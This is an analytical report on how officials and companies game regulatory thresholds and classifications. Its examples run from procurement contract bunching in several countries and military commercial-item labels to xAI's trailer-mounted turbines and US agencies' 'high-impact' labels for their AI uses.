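Coviello and colleagues divided Italian public bodies into those with leaders appointed by the central government, such as ministries and the national road authority, and those with elected leaders, such as municipalities and provinces. The bodies with appointed leaders had an excess of 274 contracts at €200,000 and 156 at €300,000, which are 2.7 and 5.8 times the number in an ordinary bin. Municipalities had an excess of 33 contracts at €200,000, with a margin of error larger than the estimate. Provinces showed at most a weak sign of bunching.

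The paper suggests that elected leaders may fear a scandal. A contract value just below a threshold is public as soon as the buyer announces the tender, but voters may not notice a slow or expensive project until years later. Cavalieri's *Third parties’ opportunism and renegotiations in public contracts* used a later change in Italy's thresholds, made in 2016, and also found less manipulation where political pressure was greater. This is consistent with the theory that officials respond more to who will be blamed than to fines.

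But the Italian contrast depends heavily on one organisation. The road authority alone had an excess of about 234 contracts at €200,000, while the ministries had 55. The road authority's managers were also unusually experienced. The busiest manager in one of its typical offices handled about 80 of the contracts in the data, against 10 in a typical municipality. People who run that many tenders know the rules well and save more by avoiding them. Coviello and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that even the elected bodies that bought most often did not bunch. They also found that bunching was not confined to southern Italy, where corruption is higher.

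Colombian buyers could also have sought a larger budget, which would have put them in a category with higher thresholds. Ivars and Olave Cruz found no sign that they did. The number of buyers did not jump at the category boundaries, and 68% of buyers stayed in the same category for all seven years. The national budget process sets each buyer's budget, and the money pays for everything the organisation does, so few would distort their budgets to get a simpler auction. The same organisations readily manipulated contract values, which they estimated themselves.

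### Wasted money or a bad rule avoided

Palguta and Pertold point out that, because of manipulation, a difference between contracts just below a threshold and contracts just above it can't simply be attributed to the rules. If officials move their most urgent projects below the threshold, for instance, those projects may finish sooner whatever procedure applies.

Coviello and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging over all the contracts near the threshold, on both sides, and comparing the result with the prediction from the fitted curves. Moving a contract across the threshold changes this average only if the contract then turns out differently. The method requires manipulated contracts to stay near the threshold, so it would fail if officials had often split them into much smaller ones.

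On this measure, manipulation by appointed Italian officials at the €300,000 threshold reduced the number of bidders by about 9, or 24%, and delays by about 25 days, or 35%. At €200,000, it reduced bidders by 5% and delays by about 10 days. Firms that had recently worked for the same body won more often at both thresholds.

Manipulation does not seem to have raised the final price. Italian firms bid by offering a discount on the engineer's estimate, and at the €300,000 threshold manipulation reduced the average discount by 2.1 percentage points. But it also reduced cost overruns, measured as a share of the agreed price, by 3.2 percentage points. By a rough calculation from these averages, the final bill was about 89% of the estimate with or without manipulation. At the €200,000 threshold, discounts rose and overruns fell, so the public probably paid slightly less.

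The effects were similar but in the opposite direction when the 2006 reform took away appointed bodies' easier procedure at €300,000. Delays on the affected contracts grew by an estimated 57 days, from an earlier average of 62 days. The number of bidders rose by 37%, but discounts did not clearly improve.

American contracts also went better under the lighter rules. Carril found that once contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 qualified for the simpler procedure, their cost overruns were about $2,800 (32%) smaller on average and their delays were 5.7 days (7%) shorter. These figures don't measure the quality of the equipment or services the government bought, but among 390 federal computing projects that officials had rated for quality, Carril found that contracts for better-rated projects tended to run more smoothly.

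Carril fits a model to these data and estimates that the stricter procedure costs the two parties $12,800 per contract on average, and that officials acting in the government's interest handle over 82% of purchases. Given these estimates, the best threshold for the government would be about $345,000. The 82% figure comes largely from the fact that contracts went worse under strict rules, which fits the model only if most officials use their freedom well, so it is not independent evidence that officials are honest.

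The Czech evidence is more worrying. Palguta and Pertold found that manipulation tripled the probability that a contract went to a firm that could hide its owners. *Concealed Ownership of Contractors, Manipulation of Tenders* (Palguta) covers more than 15,300 tenders won by joint-stock companies between 2005 and 2010. After the 2006 reform, manipulation increased much more in tenders won by firms with anonymous owners. A wish to save time doesn't obviously explain why officials would favour such firms, but a secret share in the profits would. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025), in *Discretion and political favoritism*, again found a concentration of contracts after the Czech threshold changes of 2012 and 2016, so the behaviour was not just a reaction to a new law.

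Castro and colleagues put Chile's net loss at about $99 million, of which $93 million arose in 2020. They subtract a saving of $64 million on purchases below 30 UTM from an extra cost of $163 million on larger ones. The extra cost comes from a separate emergency measure that let agencies deal directly with suppliers above the threshold, where unit prices rose by about 9.3 UTM, or $540. Officials did not need to manipulate a contract's value to use that measure, so the net loss is not a direct estimate of what manipulation costs.

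The $64 million saving is also doubtful. It depends on a fall in unit prices that was not statistically significant, and it is hard to believe that agencies saved more than half of what they actually spent on these small purchases. A safer reading is that direct deals raised prices on large contracts and had no clear effect on small ones. The paper treats the bunching itself as evidence of rent-seeking, meaning that officials used their position for private gain. But its model counts saved effort as private gain, and an honest official with too much work would save effort in the same way.

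In Colombia, Ivars and Olave Cruz found almost no harm at the lower threshold. Manipulation did not affect the number of bidders, the duration of contracts or how often the same firms won. Final payments also stayed close to the estimates, which suggests that officials did spend less and had not just recorded a low figure that they would later exceed. Some of the planned checks were still missing from their September 2025 draft.

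These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. The Czech studies measured who won contracts, the Italian and American ones how the work went, and the Chilean one what each item cost. A firm with a hidden owner may finish a road on time, and the road may still be overpriced. As Coviello and colleagues note, the Czech data had no measure of delays or overruns. The Czech results might look better with such a measure, and the Italian results might look worse with ownership records.

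What officials gained by staying below the threshold also differed by country. In Colombia, they got a quicker auction but still could not choose the winner, so they had little to sell to a corrupt firm. In Italy and the Czech Republic, they could decide which firms to invite. But Italy's anti-corruption authority collected data on every public work above €150,000, so contracts just below either Italian threshold still received some supervision. Italy also has some of the strictest procurement rules in the world, which makes it more likely that officials were avoiding rules that did little good.

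Coviello and colleagues and Carril both favour the broader explanation that giving officials freedom helps where most of them are honest and able, and does harm where they are not. This is plausible, but five countries are too few to test it, and researchers who find that manipulation did harm in a country can easily call its institutions weak afterwards. The American evidence for raising a threshold is good, because the benefits appeared after an actual increase. Raising the threshold in the Czech Republic would be rash without first requiring bidders to disclose their owners.

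### What a pile cannot show

The estimator shows roughly how many contracts were manipulated, but not which ones. In the invented example, the two bins below the threshold held 220 contracts, of which 100 would have been there without manipulation. An auditor who accused every buyer in those bins would be wrong almost half the time. To prove a single case, the auditor would need other evidence, such as an earlier cost estimate above the threshold or two orders to the same firm on the same day.

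The method also cannot separate good motives from bad ones among the contracts bunched near the threshold as a group. Coviello and colleagues set out a model in which some officials manipulate a contract to get a better builder, and others do so only because the better builder also pays a bribe. Both cases lead to good work and repeated wins by the same firm, and the researchers accept that their data cannot distinguish the two.

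The estimator also needs many cases. Few developers train models near 10^26 operations, so nobody could fit a reliable curve to frontier models' compute totals and look for an unusual cluster below the legal threshold.

Finally, as in the water company example, a histogram of values cannot reveal relabelling that leaves the value unchanged. Carril's data have this limitation, because federal purchases labelled "commercial item" qualify for simplified procedures up to a far higher value, and the records did not show which contracts were eligible. Food contracts hardly bunched at $100,000, while electronic equipment contracts bunched heavily. Carril attributes this to the exception, since food is usually an ordinary commercial product and government electronics often are not. The smooth histogram for food therefore shows that officials had little reason to shrink those contracts, but it does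 not show whether they had labelled them correctly.

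## Evidence of relabelling in procurement, vehicle and air-pollution rules

Relabelling doesn't show up in histograms, so the evidence for it comes from people who compared the label with what it described, such as auditors who read contract files and campaigners who photographed a power plant from the air.

### Military parts labelled as commercial

When the US military needs a spare part that only one company makes, it has no competing bids to compare. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Contract Pricing* points out that there may also be no market price, because the government is sometimes the only buyer. The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 requires such a seller to disclose what the part costs and certify that the figures are accurate, complete and current. The requirement applies above a threshold, which was $2 million for most of the years since 2018. Congress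 raised the threshold to $10 million for contracts signed after June 2026.

Commercial products are exempt, on the theory that ordinary customers already keep the price down. The legal definition is broad, covering products "of a type" that the public uses, products that a company has offered for sale but never sold, and commercial products with minor modifications for the military. Once a contracting officer accepts the label, the law forbids demanding certified cost data, even from a company with no competitors. The watchdog group POGO says in *In for a TransDigm, Out for Billions* that industry developed this definition and Congress enacted it in the 1990s. If so, some of the sales described below relied on a gap that Congress had left open, and the sellers did not have to game the definition.

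The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, counted 136 sole-source contracts for spare parts that the Defense Logistics Agency awarded in fiscal years 2015 to 2019. In 77 of them, or 57%, the agency could not require certified data because the parts counted as commercial. The count does not show how many of the 77 labels were right.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2015), the Defense Department's internal watchdog, reviewed nine sole-source contracts with Robertson Fuel Systems. On six of them, contracting officers had labelled the items commercial, but the auditors found no evidence of any commercial sales. The auditors blamed poor guidance, especially on what counts as a minor modification, so the officers may have misunderstood the rule. On the other three contracts, the officers correctly labelled the items noncommercial but then obtained neither certified data nor a waiver,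 so the label had no effect.

A doubtful label does not always lead to overpaying. In another audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2015) examined $23 million of the $104 million that the Defense Logistics Agency's aviation branch had spent on sole-source parts from General Electric. The contracting officer had relied on earlier decisions that the parts were commercial, without checking them or keeping the paperwork, but the prices were generally fair. Reusing old labels to save work fits the model of officials in the theory section, but habit would also explain what the audit found.

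The best-known case concerns TransDigm, which makes aviation parts. Members of Congress had asked whether the military was paying the company too much. Federal News Network reports that six of the eight Defense Logistics Agency officials who worked on TransDigm's contracts had asked for cost data, and that the company refused each time. It did give the data to the auditors, who concluded that $16 million of the $26 million the military paid for a sample of parts was excess profit. The military therefore paid about 2.6 times what the parts would have cost at a profit the auditors considered reasonable.

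The DoD Office of Inspector General (2019) explained that a sole supplier could refuse to provide cost data because the rules are looser for both commercial items and small contracts. TransDigm therefore had two ways to avoid the duty, only one of which depended on the commercial label. The auditors also noted that the only contract in the sample with a reasonable profit was the only one for which the officer had used cost data. This suggests that cost data may help limit excess profits, but the evidence is a single contract.

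*When Compliance Is Not Enough* (2019), a post on the law blog Inside Government Contracts, stresses that the auditors confirmed TransDigm and the contracting officers had complied with the Act. The DoD inspector general could only ask for a voluntary refund, and in May 2019, under pressure from Congress, TransDigm agreed to pay back about $16 million. Another congressional letter led the inspector general's office to open a second, wider audit of the company.

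The commercial label does not explain all overpriced parts. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2015) summarised its 32 reports on spare-parts prices since 1998 and counted 20 in which the department had not received fair prices and only three in which it had. The department overspent by about $154.9 million. It had failed to analyse prices properly for noncommercial parts as well as commercial ones.

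*Show Your Hand* examines whether the duty would have helped if it had applied, by comparing contracts just above the Act's threshold with contracts just below it, assuming they are otherwise alike. Below the threshold, an official may rely on personal judgment that a price is reasonable, but above it the official must either obtain accounting data or expect several bids. Contracts above the threshold attracted more bids, and the parties renegotiated them less often.

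These results contrast with Carril's finding that American contracts went better under lighter rules. Both can be right, because Carril studied a much lower threshold and a duty that mostly added procedure, while the duty in *Show Your Hand* gives the official either information or competition. However, Palguta and Pertold's warning about comparing contracts on either side of a manipulated threshold applies here too. Some of the benefit must also come from the extra bids, which a military buyer with a single supplier can't get, so the study supports the duty less strongly for the sort of part that TransDigm sold than it does in general.

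The Defense Department has tried to make the commercial label matter less. In March 2019 it told its agencies to report contractors that refuse outright to provide cost data. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) recommended that Air Force and Army contracting officers request uncertified cost data whenever they negotiate a sole-source commercial contract, and that they report refusals. This approach avoids arguments about whether a fuel tank is commercial, but a company with no competitors can still refuse to provide the data.

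### Works, supplies and services in the EU

EU procurement thresholds depend on what a public body is buying. In 2026 and 2027, a city must advertise a contract for supplies or most services across the Union if it is worth at least €216,000. For building works, the threshold is €5,404,000, 25 times as much. A city with a €2 million contract for new street lighting would avoid a Europe-wide tender if it could classify the contract as works rather than supplies. Directive 2014/24, the main procurement law, classifies a contract that mixes works with supplies or services by its main subject.

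The Court of Justice classifies a contract by what the buyer gets and pays little attention to its title. The city of Cologne signed a 30-year lease of exhibition halls that a private company was to build. Leases of existing buildings are exempt from the tendering rules, so treating the deal as a lease avoided the entire tendering procedure. The European Commission sued, and in *Commission v Germany* (2009, case C-536/07) the Court held that the deal was a works contract because its main object was the construction of halls to the city's own specifications. By then the halls had been in use for more than three years.

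Vienna's public housing body also leased an office building before it was built, and the Commission sued again but lost. In *Commission v Austria* (2021, case C-537/19), the Court found no proof that the tenant had a decisive influence on the design, beyond what a tenant of a new building would normally ask for. The two contracts looked much alike but differed in who had controlled the design, which a court can establish only from plans and correspondence.

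The Court treats contract splitting in a similar way. The German municipality of Niedernhausen hired an engineering firm to plan the renovation of a public hall, and awarded the planning in stages that each fell below the threshold for services. In *Commission v Germany* (2012, case C-574/10), the Court treated the stages as one contract because they served a single economic and technical function. The current directive forbids any division that has the effect of escaping the rules, unless the buyer has objective reasons for it. The Commission therefore doesn't have to prove that the buyer intended to evade the rules, which is usually the hardest part of a gaming case.

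### Vans, trucks and heavier cars

Import specialists at the port of Baltimore noticed Ford's Transit Connect conversions during an ordinary review of one of the company's customs entries, and asked headquarters which tariff applied, according to the resulting ruling (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, 2013). On a van with a hypothetical declared value of $20,000, the duty would be $500 at the passenger rate and $5,000 at the cargo rate, so Ford would gain as long as it could fit and remove the seats for less than $4,500.

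The dispute that followed concerned a single customs entry of 2012 vans, which *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (U.S. Court of International Trade, 2017) identifies by a 6 or 7 in the sixth place of the vehicle identification number. The legal test came from an earlier case. According to the summary in a U.S. government brief, a vehicle gets the passenger rate only if its purpose of carrying people outweighs that of carrying goods, and a vehicle equally suited to both is charged the cargo rate.

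The two courts disagreed about when to apply the test. The trade court looked at the vans as they crossed the border, with seats and windows, and ruled for Ford. The Federal Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019) held that, because the tariff uses the word "designed", courts must also consider the vans' intended use, including what Ford did to them after import. The rear seats were a clue to that use, since Ford had fitted a cheaper version without headrests. Business groups asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but it declined in June 2020, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (2020). Ford settled in 2024, eleven years after the customs ruling.

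The more valuable label depends on the law. Removable rear seats helped Ford declare a passenger vehicle at the port, but under American fuel-economy rules they helped a manufacturer declare a truck. For the model years 1996 to 2004, a manufacturer's cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon and its light trucks only 20.7. The regulations counted a vehicle as a light truck if, among other things, its rear seats came out to leave a flat floor for cargo. A manufacturer whose vehicles all did 22 miles per gallon would owe nothing if they were trucks but about $300 for each one if they were cars, because the fine was $5.50 for every tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard.

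This was visible without an investigation because the definition was public and manufacturers reported their classifications. The regulator narrowed the truck category from the 2011 model year, moving more than a million two-wheel-drive sport utility vehicles a year into the car class. Four-wheel-drive models can still qualify as trucks by meeting four of five measurements, including 20 centimetres of clearance under the body, which engineers can design a vehicle to meet. The label has mattered less since July 2025 because Congress cut the fine to zero.

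Japan's fuel-economy targets fall in steps as cars get heavier, so a car just below a step faces a tougher target than one a few kilograms above it. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that the weights of Japanese cars bunch just above the steps. They estimate that manufacturers had made about a tenth of cars heavier in response to the rule, by 110 kilograms on average. This is redesign, not relabelling, and it is worse in one respect, because extra weight makes a car burn more fuel and do more harm in a crash, while a false label leaves the product unchanged. Ito and Sallee could detect the redesign because weights are on record for every model, but no similar statistic exists for whether a fuel tank is truly commercial.

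### Gas turbines on trailers

The AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, needed electricity for its data centres around Memphis sooner than the grid could deliver it. It ran as many as 35 gas turbines at the first site. TechSpot's *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center* says a local rule let generators operate for up to 364 days without a permit. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that the company later removed 20 of the turbines and obtained permits for the other 15.

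For the second data centre, xAI put its turbines a mile away in Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi. The relevant categories were stationary and mobile sources of pollution. Anyone building a stationary source must first get a permit. If the source could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year, the owner must also model its effect on the surrounding air and install the best available controls. Mobile sources, a category meant for things like cars and locomotives, are exempt from this permit.

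On 25 July 2025 an xAI executive wrote to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the company's plans for turbines. Four days later the department replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines needed no permit. It called them "mobile" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and "temporary" because each would stay for less than twelve months. NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the civil rights organisation's lawsuit against xAI, quotes the letter. By November, 18 turbines were supplying the data centre, and by December the site had 27.

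The label saved money on controls but mainly saved time. The company also applied for a permit for permanent turbines in August 2025 and got it about 200 days later. The NAACP's experts estimate that the 27 temporary turbines could have emitted about 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, while the permanent plant would emit almost 425. The first figure is an upper limit from one side in a lawsuit, but it would have to be nearly seven times too high for the turbines to fall below the 250-ton threshold.

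xAI's consultants reported each batch of turbines to the regulator by email. The public learned the details because the NAACP and its lawyers obtained the correspondence and had the site photographed from the air. NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) includes a thermal image from 31 October 2025 that shows at least nine turbines running. It also describes concrete pads, transformers and exhaust stacks about three storeys high, which are hard to reconcile with calling the turbines "mobile".

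The legal argument for the label was weak. The complaint quotes a federal definition under which a turbine is stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". Mississippi's list of exemptions includes mobile sources, recreational heaters and equipment for preparing food, but not temporary equipment. Still, the company had a letter from the responsible agency, so the case is more fairly described as a lenient classification by an official, which the company sought and used, than as deception of the state.

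In January 2026 the EPA (2026) issued new standards for turbines and stated that it had always regulated even portable ones as stationary sources. It also created a lighter category for temporary turbines, which may stay in one place for up to 24 months and can mostly rely on the manufacturer's certificate. The agency evidently expected people to abuse this category, because it added three conditions:

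- If a turbine stays longer than 24 months, it was never temporary, and the owner is liable for the whole period.
- An owner may not swap one temporary turbine for another to extend the time.
- Moving a turbine within the same site does not restart the clock.

The EPA's rule partly closes the loophole that TechSpot's headline says it shut. Under the rule, putting a turbine on a trailer does not make it mobile. The rule also has a category with lighter emission standards, but qualifying for it does not in itself remove the need for a construction permit. The law firm Clark Hill sees more hope for data centres in the rule, because the EPA accepted that it could in theory regulate portable turbines as mobile engines. The rule leaves room for that if the EPA ever writes emission standards for such engines. The EPA declined to exempt portable turbines now because they might then have faced no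 standards at all.

Another part of the EPA's rule shows how hard it is to remove every notch. Turbines burning oil are allowed to emit more nitrogen oxides than turbines burning gas. To stop operators from adding a little oil to get the looser limit, the EPA applies that limit only when more than half the fuel is something other than gas. But the EPA admits that a plant could burn 51% oil for one minute and get the looser limit for the entire hour. Operators told the agency that most turbines can't switch fuels at full load, so doing this is probably not worthwhile.

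The court issued its first important rulings in the Southaven case in October 2026. The Justice Department had asked to join the lawsuit and have it dismissed, arguing that the data centre mattered to national security and that Mississippi had decided no permit was necessary (*The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*). On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the department join but refused to dismiss the case (Mississippi Today, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). On 30 October she rejected xAI's own motion and held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). She also confirmed that the NAACP had the right to sue (Ireland, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven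 Turbines Lawsuit*, 2026).

The court rejected the label but did not order the turbines shut down. Brown had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for an injunction, and on 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). The site had meanwhile grown to 69 temporary turbines. Mississippi set dates for retiring them but let some run past their original deadline (News From The States, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*). The extension is up to five months, so a turbine that the state exempted because it would stay for less than twelve months may stay for seventeen. In November the state's permit board upheld the permit for 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

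If the company loses, it could face a penalty of up to $124,426 for each day of violation. A full year of violations would come to about $45 million at that rate, or 0.2% of the $20 billion it has announced for Southaven. A fine of that size would hardly change the decision of a company in a hurry, though an order to switch off the turbines might.

The same regulator has been much stricter with the same company where it had no written exemption of its own to defend. Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* reports that state inspectors visited the company's land in July 2026, one day after a meeting revealed that building had begun without water permits. Within a month the department had sent two notices of violation, at the maximum of $25,000 a day. On the turbines, it responded to Brown's ruling by pointing out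 that it was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it.

### Cases that somebody found

All of these cases are known because someone had a reason to look. Members of Congress wrote letters about TransDigm, specialists in Baltimore checked an entry, and people in Southaven could hear the turbines at night. Such cases don't show how common relabelling is. The GAO counted every sole-source parts contract at one agency but did not test the labels, while the inspector general tested labels on nine Robertson contracts that it had not chosen at random. Robertson's six out of nine therefore can't be applied to the GAO's 77 contracts. To estimate a rate for those 77, an auditor would have to draw contracts from them at random and check each label against sales records.

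The known cases probably also overrepresent things that are easy to see. A camera on an aeroplane can detect a turbine's heat, and anyone at the port can see that a van's seats have been removed. But a program that ranks benefit claims looks the same from outside whether its owner calls it AI or business analytics, so an investigator would need the owner's records to know there was anything to question.

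## How government agencies classify their own activities

An agency that classifies its own work can also benefit from choosing a label that brings less scrutiny, though it gains mostly time and independence rather than money. American agencies had this choice long before they used AI, because the label on a new regulation determines whether the White House reviews it.

### "Significant" regulations

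Under Executive Order 12866 of 1993, agencies send "significant" regulations to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). A regulation is significant if, for example, it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or if it raises a new policy issue. If it meets the $100 million threshold, the agency must also supply a full analysis of costs and benefits. The agency proposes the label, and OIRA can overrule it. But the agency also estimates the economic effect, much as Italian public bodies estimated the contract values that determined which procedure they had to follow.

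*Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review* (Nou, 2013) argues that agencies can protect a policy by making it harder for the president to review. They can issue guidance instead of a regulation, choose their timing, vary the quality of their cost-benefit analysis, or build alliances with other institutions. Only some of these tactics are gaming in the sense used here. Building alliances, for example, doesn't change the form or description of a policy. Nou offers hypotheses for others to test, for example about how agencies will respond to a change of president, but does not count how often agencies use these tactics.

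Agencies can also split a regulation to stay below the $100 million line. For example, three related measures that each affect the economy by $60 million a year would fall below it if the agency issued them separately. *Regulatory Bundling* (Nou and Stiglitz, 2018) found that how agencies combine and split regulations varied widely between agencies, and that final regulations seemed to cover more subjects than their proposals. It also points to an incentive to combine regulations, since a 2017 order by President Trump told agencies to repeal two regulations for every new one.

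This is weak evidence of avoidance. An agency may add subjects to a final regulation because the public asked for them, and Nou and Stiglitz call their data analysis preliminary.

The best argument against trying to stop agencies from avoiding White House review of their regulations is that it may not be worth the effort. *Responding to Agency Avoidance of OIRA* (Mendelson and Wiener, 2014) lists possible tactics, such as understating a regulation's impact or splitting it up, but also discusses why agencies cooperate with OIRA, the office that conducts the review. Mendelson and Wiener expect agencies to answer each countermeasure with another move, so they want the White House to weigh the costs and benefits of each response, including doing nothing, just as OIRA asks agencies to do for regulations. Sometimes amending the rule is enough. Independent agencies were historically outside this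 review through a gap in the law rather than any tactic of their own, and President Trump ordered them into it in February 2025.

### The high-impact label for government AI

The same White House office, OMB, sets the rules for most of the government's own AI. Its current memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), defines AI as "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on areas such as civil rights, access to jobs and public services, or health and safety. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, assess their impact, have someone uninvolved in their development review the assessment, monitor the results, train staff and offer people a way to appeal.

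The Biden administration used two labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". The new memorandum merges them and keeps most of the safeguards, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains. Both versions list areas of use that agencies must presume to be covered. The old presumption applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome in a listed area, while the new one applies to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision in one.

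That change makes the presumption nearly circular, because it applies only after an agency finds that the AI is a principal basis, which is usually the point in dispute. In practice, agencies seem to presume that everything in a listed area is high-impact and then argue that the output is not a principal basis. The memorandum notes elsewhere that AI can create risks when it "merely informs" a decision, but it does not require the safeguards in such cases.

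An agency has four ways to avoid the safeguards for a use that looks high-impact:

| Route | What the memorandum requires |
|---|---|
| Decide that the use does not meet the definition | For listed uses, an official documents the decision for the agency's chief AI officer, who gives it to OMB on request |
| Obtain a waiver | The chief AI officer finds in writing that a safeguard would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, tells OMB within 30 days and recertifies the waiver every year |
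| Run a pilot | The chief AI officer certifies a project of limited scale and duration, which still applies the safeguards where practicable |
| Stop using the AI | The agency discontinues it safely |

Agencies must publish summaries of waivers and of decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. The chief AI officer can also restore the high-impact label at any time. But this officer works for the agency that would have to do the extra work, and nobody outside the agency has to approve the decision. Removing the label is easier than getting a waiver, because the agency doesn't have to show that a safeguard would do harm or justify the exemption again each year.

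Agencies use these routes roughly as the notch model predicts. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the government's 2025 inventory contains 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but decided were not. Waivers are rare. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found one in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The Department of Energy had waived the tool's independent review even though it classified the tool as not high-impact, which meant it didn't need a review.

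### What the inventories record

Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also asks them for information about waivers. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, of which 445, or 12.3%, were high-impact. In 2024, agencies gave one of the older labels to 351 uses, or 16.5%.

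Part of the fall comes from NASA, which reported 425 uses, up from 18 the year before. NASA told FedScoop that it had started to include research projects and that its actual use had not changed much. Without NASA, the share would have fallen from about 16% to about 14%. The 110 uses that agencies decided were not high-impact could account for the rest, but the inventories do not show how many would have carried a label under the old rules.

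The share also varies greatly between agencies, according to figures from Government Executive (2026) and FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*

| Agency | AI uses in 2025 | Share called high-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 447 | Under 1% (two uses) |
| NASA | 425 | Under 1% (one use) |
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | About 240 | 23% |

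The agencies' different missions explain some of this variation. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, where AI helps doctors read breast exams, while most of NASA's projects are research. The low figure for Health and Human Services is harder to explain, because the definition explicitly covers human health. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

Brookings also matched more than 1,000 individual uses across the two years by agency and name. Of the 207 that had one of the older labels, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not. Only eight uses without an older label became high-impact. An honest official would also have removed more labels than they added, because the test had narrowed from AI that "significantly influences" an outcome to AI that is a principal basis for it. Agencies cited the "principal basis" wording for more than half of the 32 downgrades. These included nine law-enforcement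 uses at the Justice Department, some of which help the FBI sort threats by urgency.

The Department of Health and Human Services receives hundreds of reports a day about the safety of children who have left its care after arriving in the country alone. Its 2024 inventory listed a "safety-impacting" tool for "triaging" these reports, meant to recommend which to handle first. The 2025 inventory lists a very similar tool for "structuring" the reports and does not mention priorities. The department says this tool is not high-impact because it only extracts data and checks that forms are complete. An investigator would need to find out whether the department changed what the tool does or only how it describes it.

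If the department really removed the ranking function, it made the tool less risky, and the lighter label may be right. If the tool still ranks reports, the department has only narrowed the tool's stated purpose and left children with less protection. The software's settings and the order in which staff open the reports could show whether the tool still ranks them, which an inventory entry cannot.

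### Labels that changed around the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards for high-impact AI in place or stop using it. Before then the high-impact label had little effect on them, so a cluster of changes around that date might suggest gaming. FedScoop found several such changes. The Environmental Protection Agency removed the label from a records management system, and the Department of Energy removed it from two Microsoft Copilot tools. Veterans Affairs moved four uses back to an earlier stage of development or retired them, but filled in the safeguard information for its 90 deployed high-impact uses.

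The deadline may simply have made officials read the definition properly. "High-impact" is an odd label for a general office assistant such as Copilot, so Energy may have been correcting an overcautious classification.

The Department of Homeland Security's July changes are more troubling. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information it had published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tool back to pilot status, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. A genuine pilot needs a certificate from the chief AI officer and limits on its scale and duration, so an auditor could ask to see both.

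The department also made one label stricter, classifying a Transportation Security Administration screening tool as high-impact and publishing information about its safeguards. Officials who were only trying to save work would have had no reason to do this.

Some agencies kept the high-impact label without meeting its requirements. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. An agency that can ignore the requirements without consequences gains little by dropping the label, which may be one reason so few of the matched uses were downgraded. If OMB enforced the safeguards more strictly, agencies might relabel more uses.

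### Screening job applicants

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that they were using the high-impact label too often. OPM's *Hey Siri, hire a federal employee* attributes the government's average hiring time of 87 days partly to agencies being too cautious about AI. This fits the notch model, in which a nervous official picks the stricter category to avoid blame.

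OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) accepts that OMB presumes AI for pre-employment screening to be high-impact. But it advises that tools that screen résumés, or even recommend rejecting applicants, are typically not a principal basis for the decision if an official independently reviews the record and reaches the decision from it. OPM adds that a signature is not enough, and that the agency must treat the tool as high-impact if officials in practice approve its output without checking the applications.

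This is a reasonable reading of the definition, but it is difficult to apply where AI would save the most time. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and an official needs ten minutes to read each application. Reading them all takes about 83 hours, with or without an AI summary. Reading only the 50 that the AI recommends takes about eight hours, but the AI has in effect rejected the other 450 people, which OPM would call a high-impact use.

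OPM also has an interest in the answer, because it is adding AI features to the hiring software it provides to other agencies. It consulted OMB, but describes its conclusions as its own views and leaves each agency to decide. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step, but objected that a tool can strongly affect who gets a job and still fall outside the safeguards (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026).

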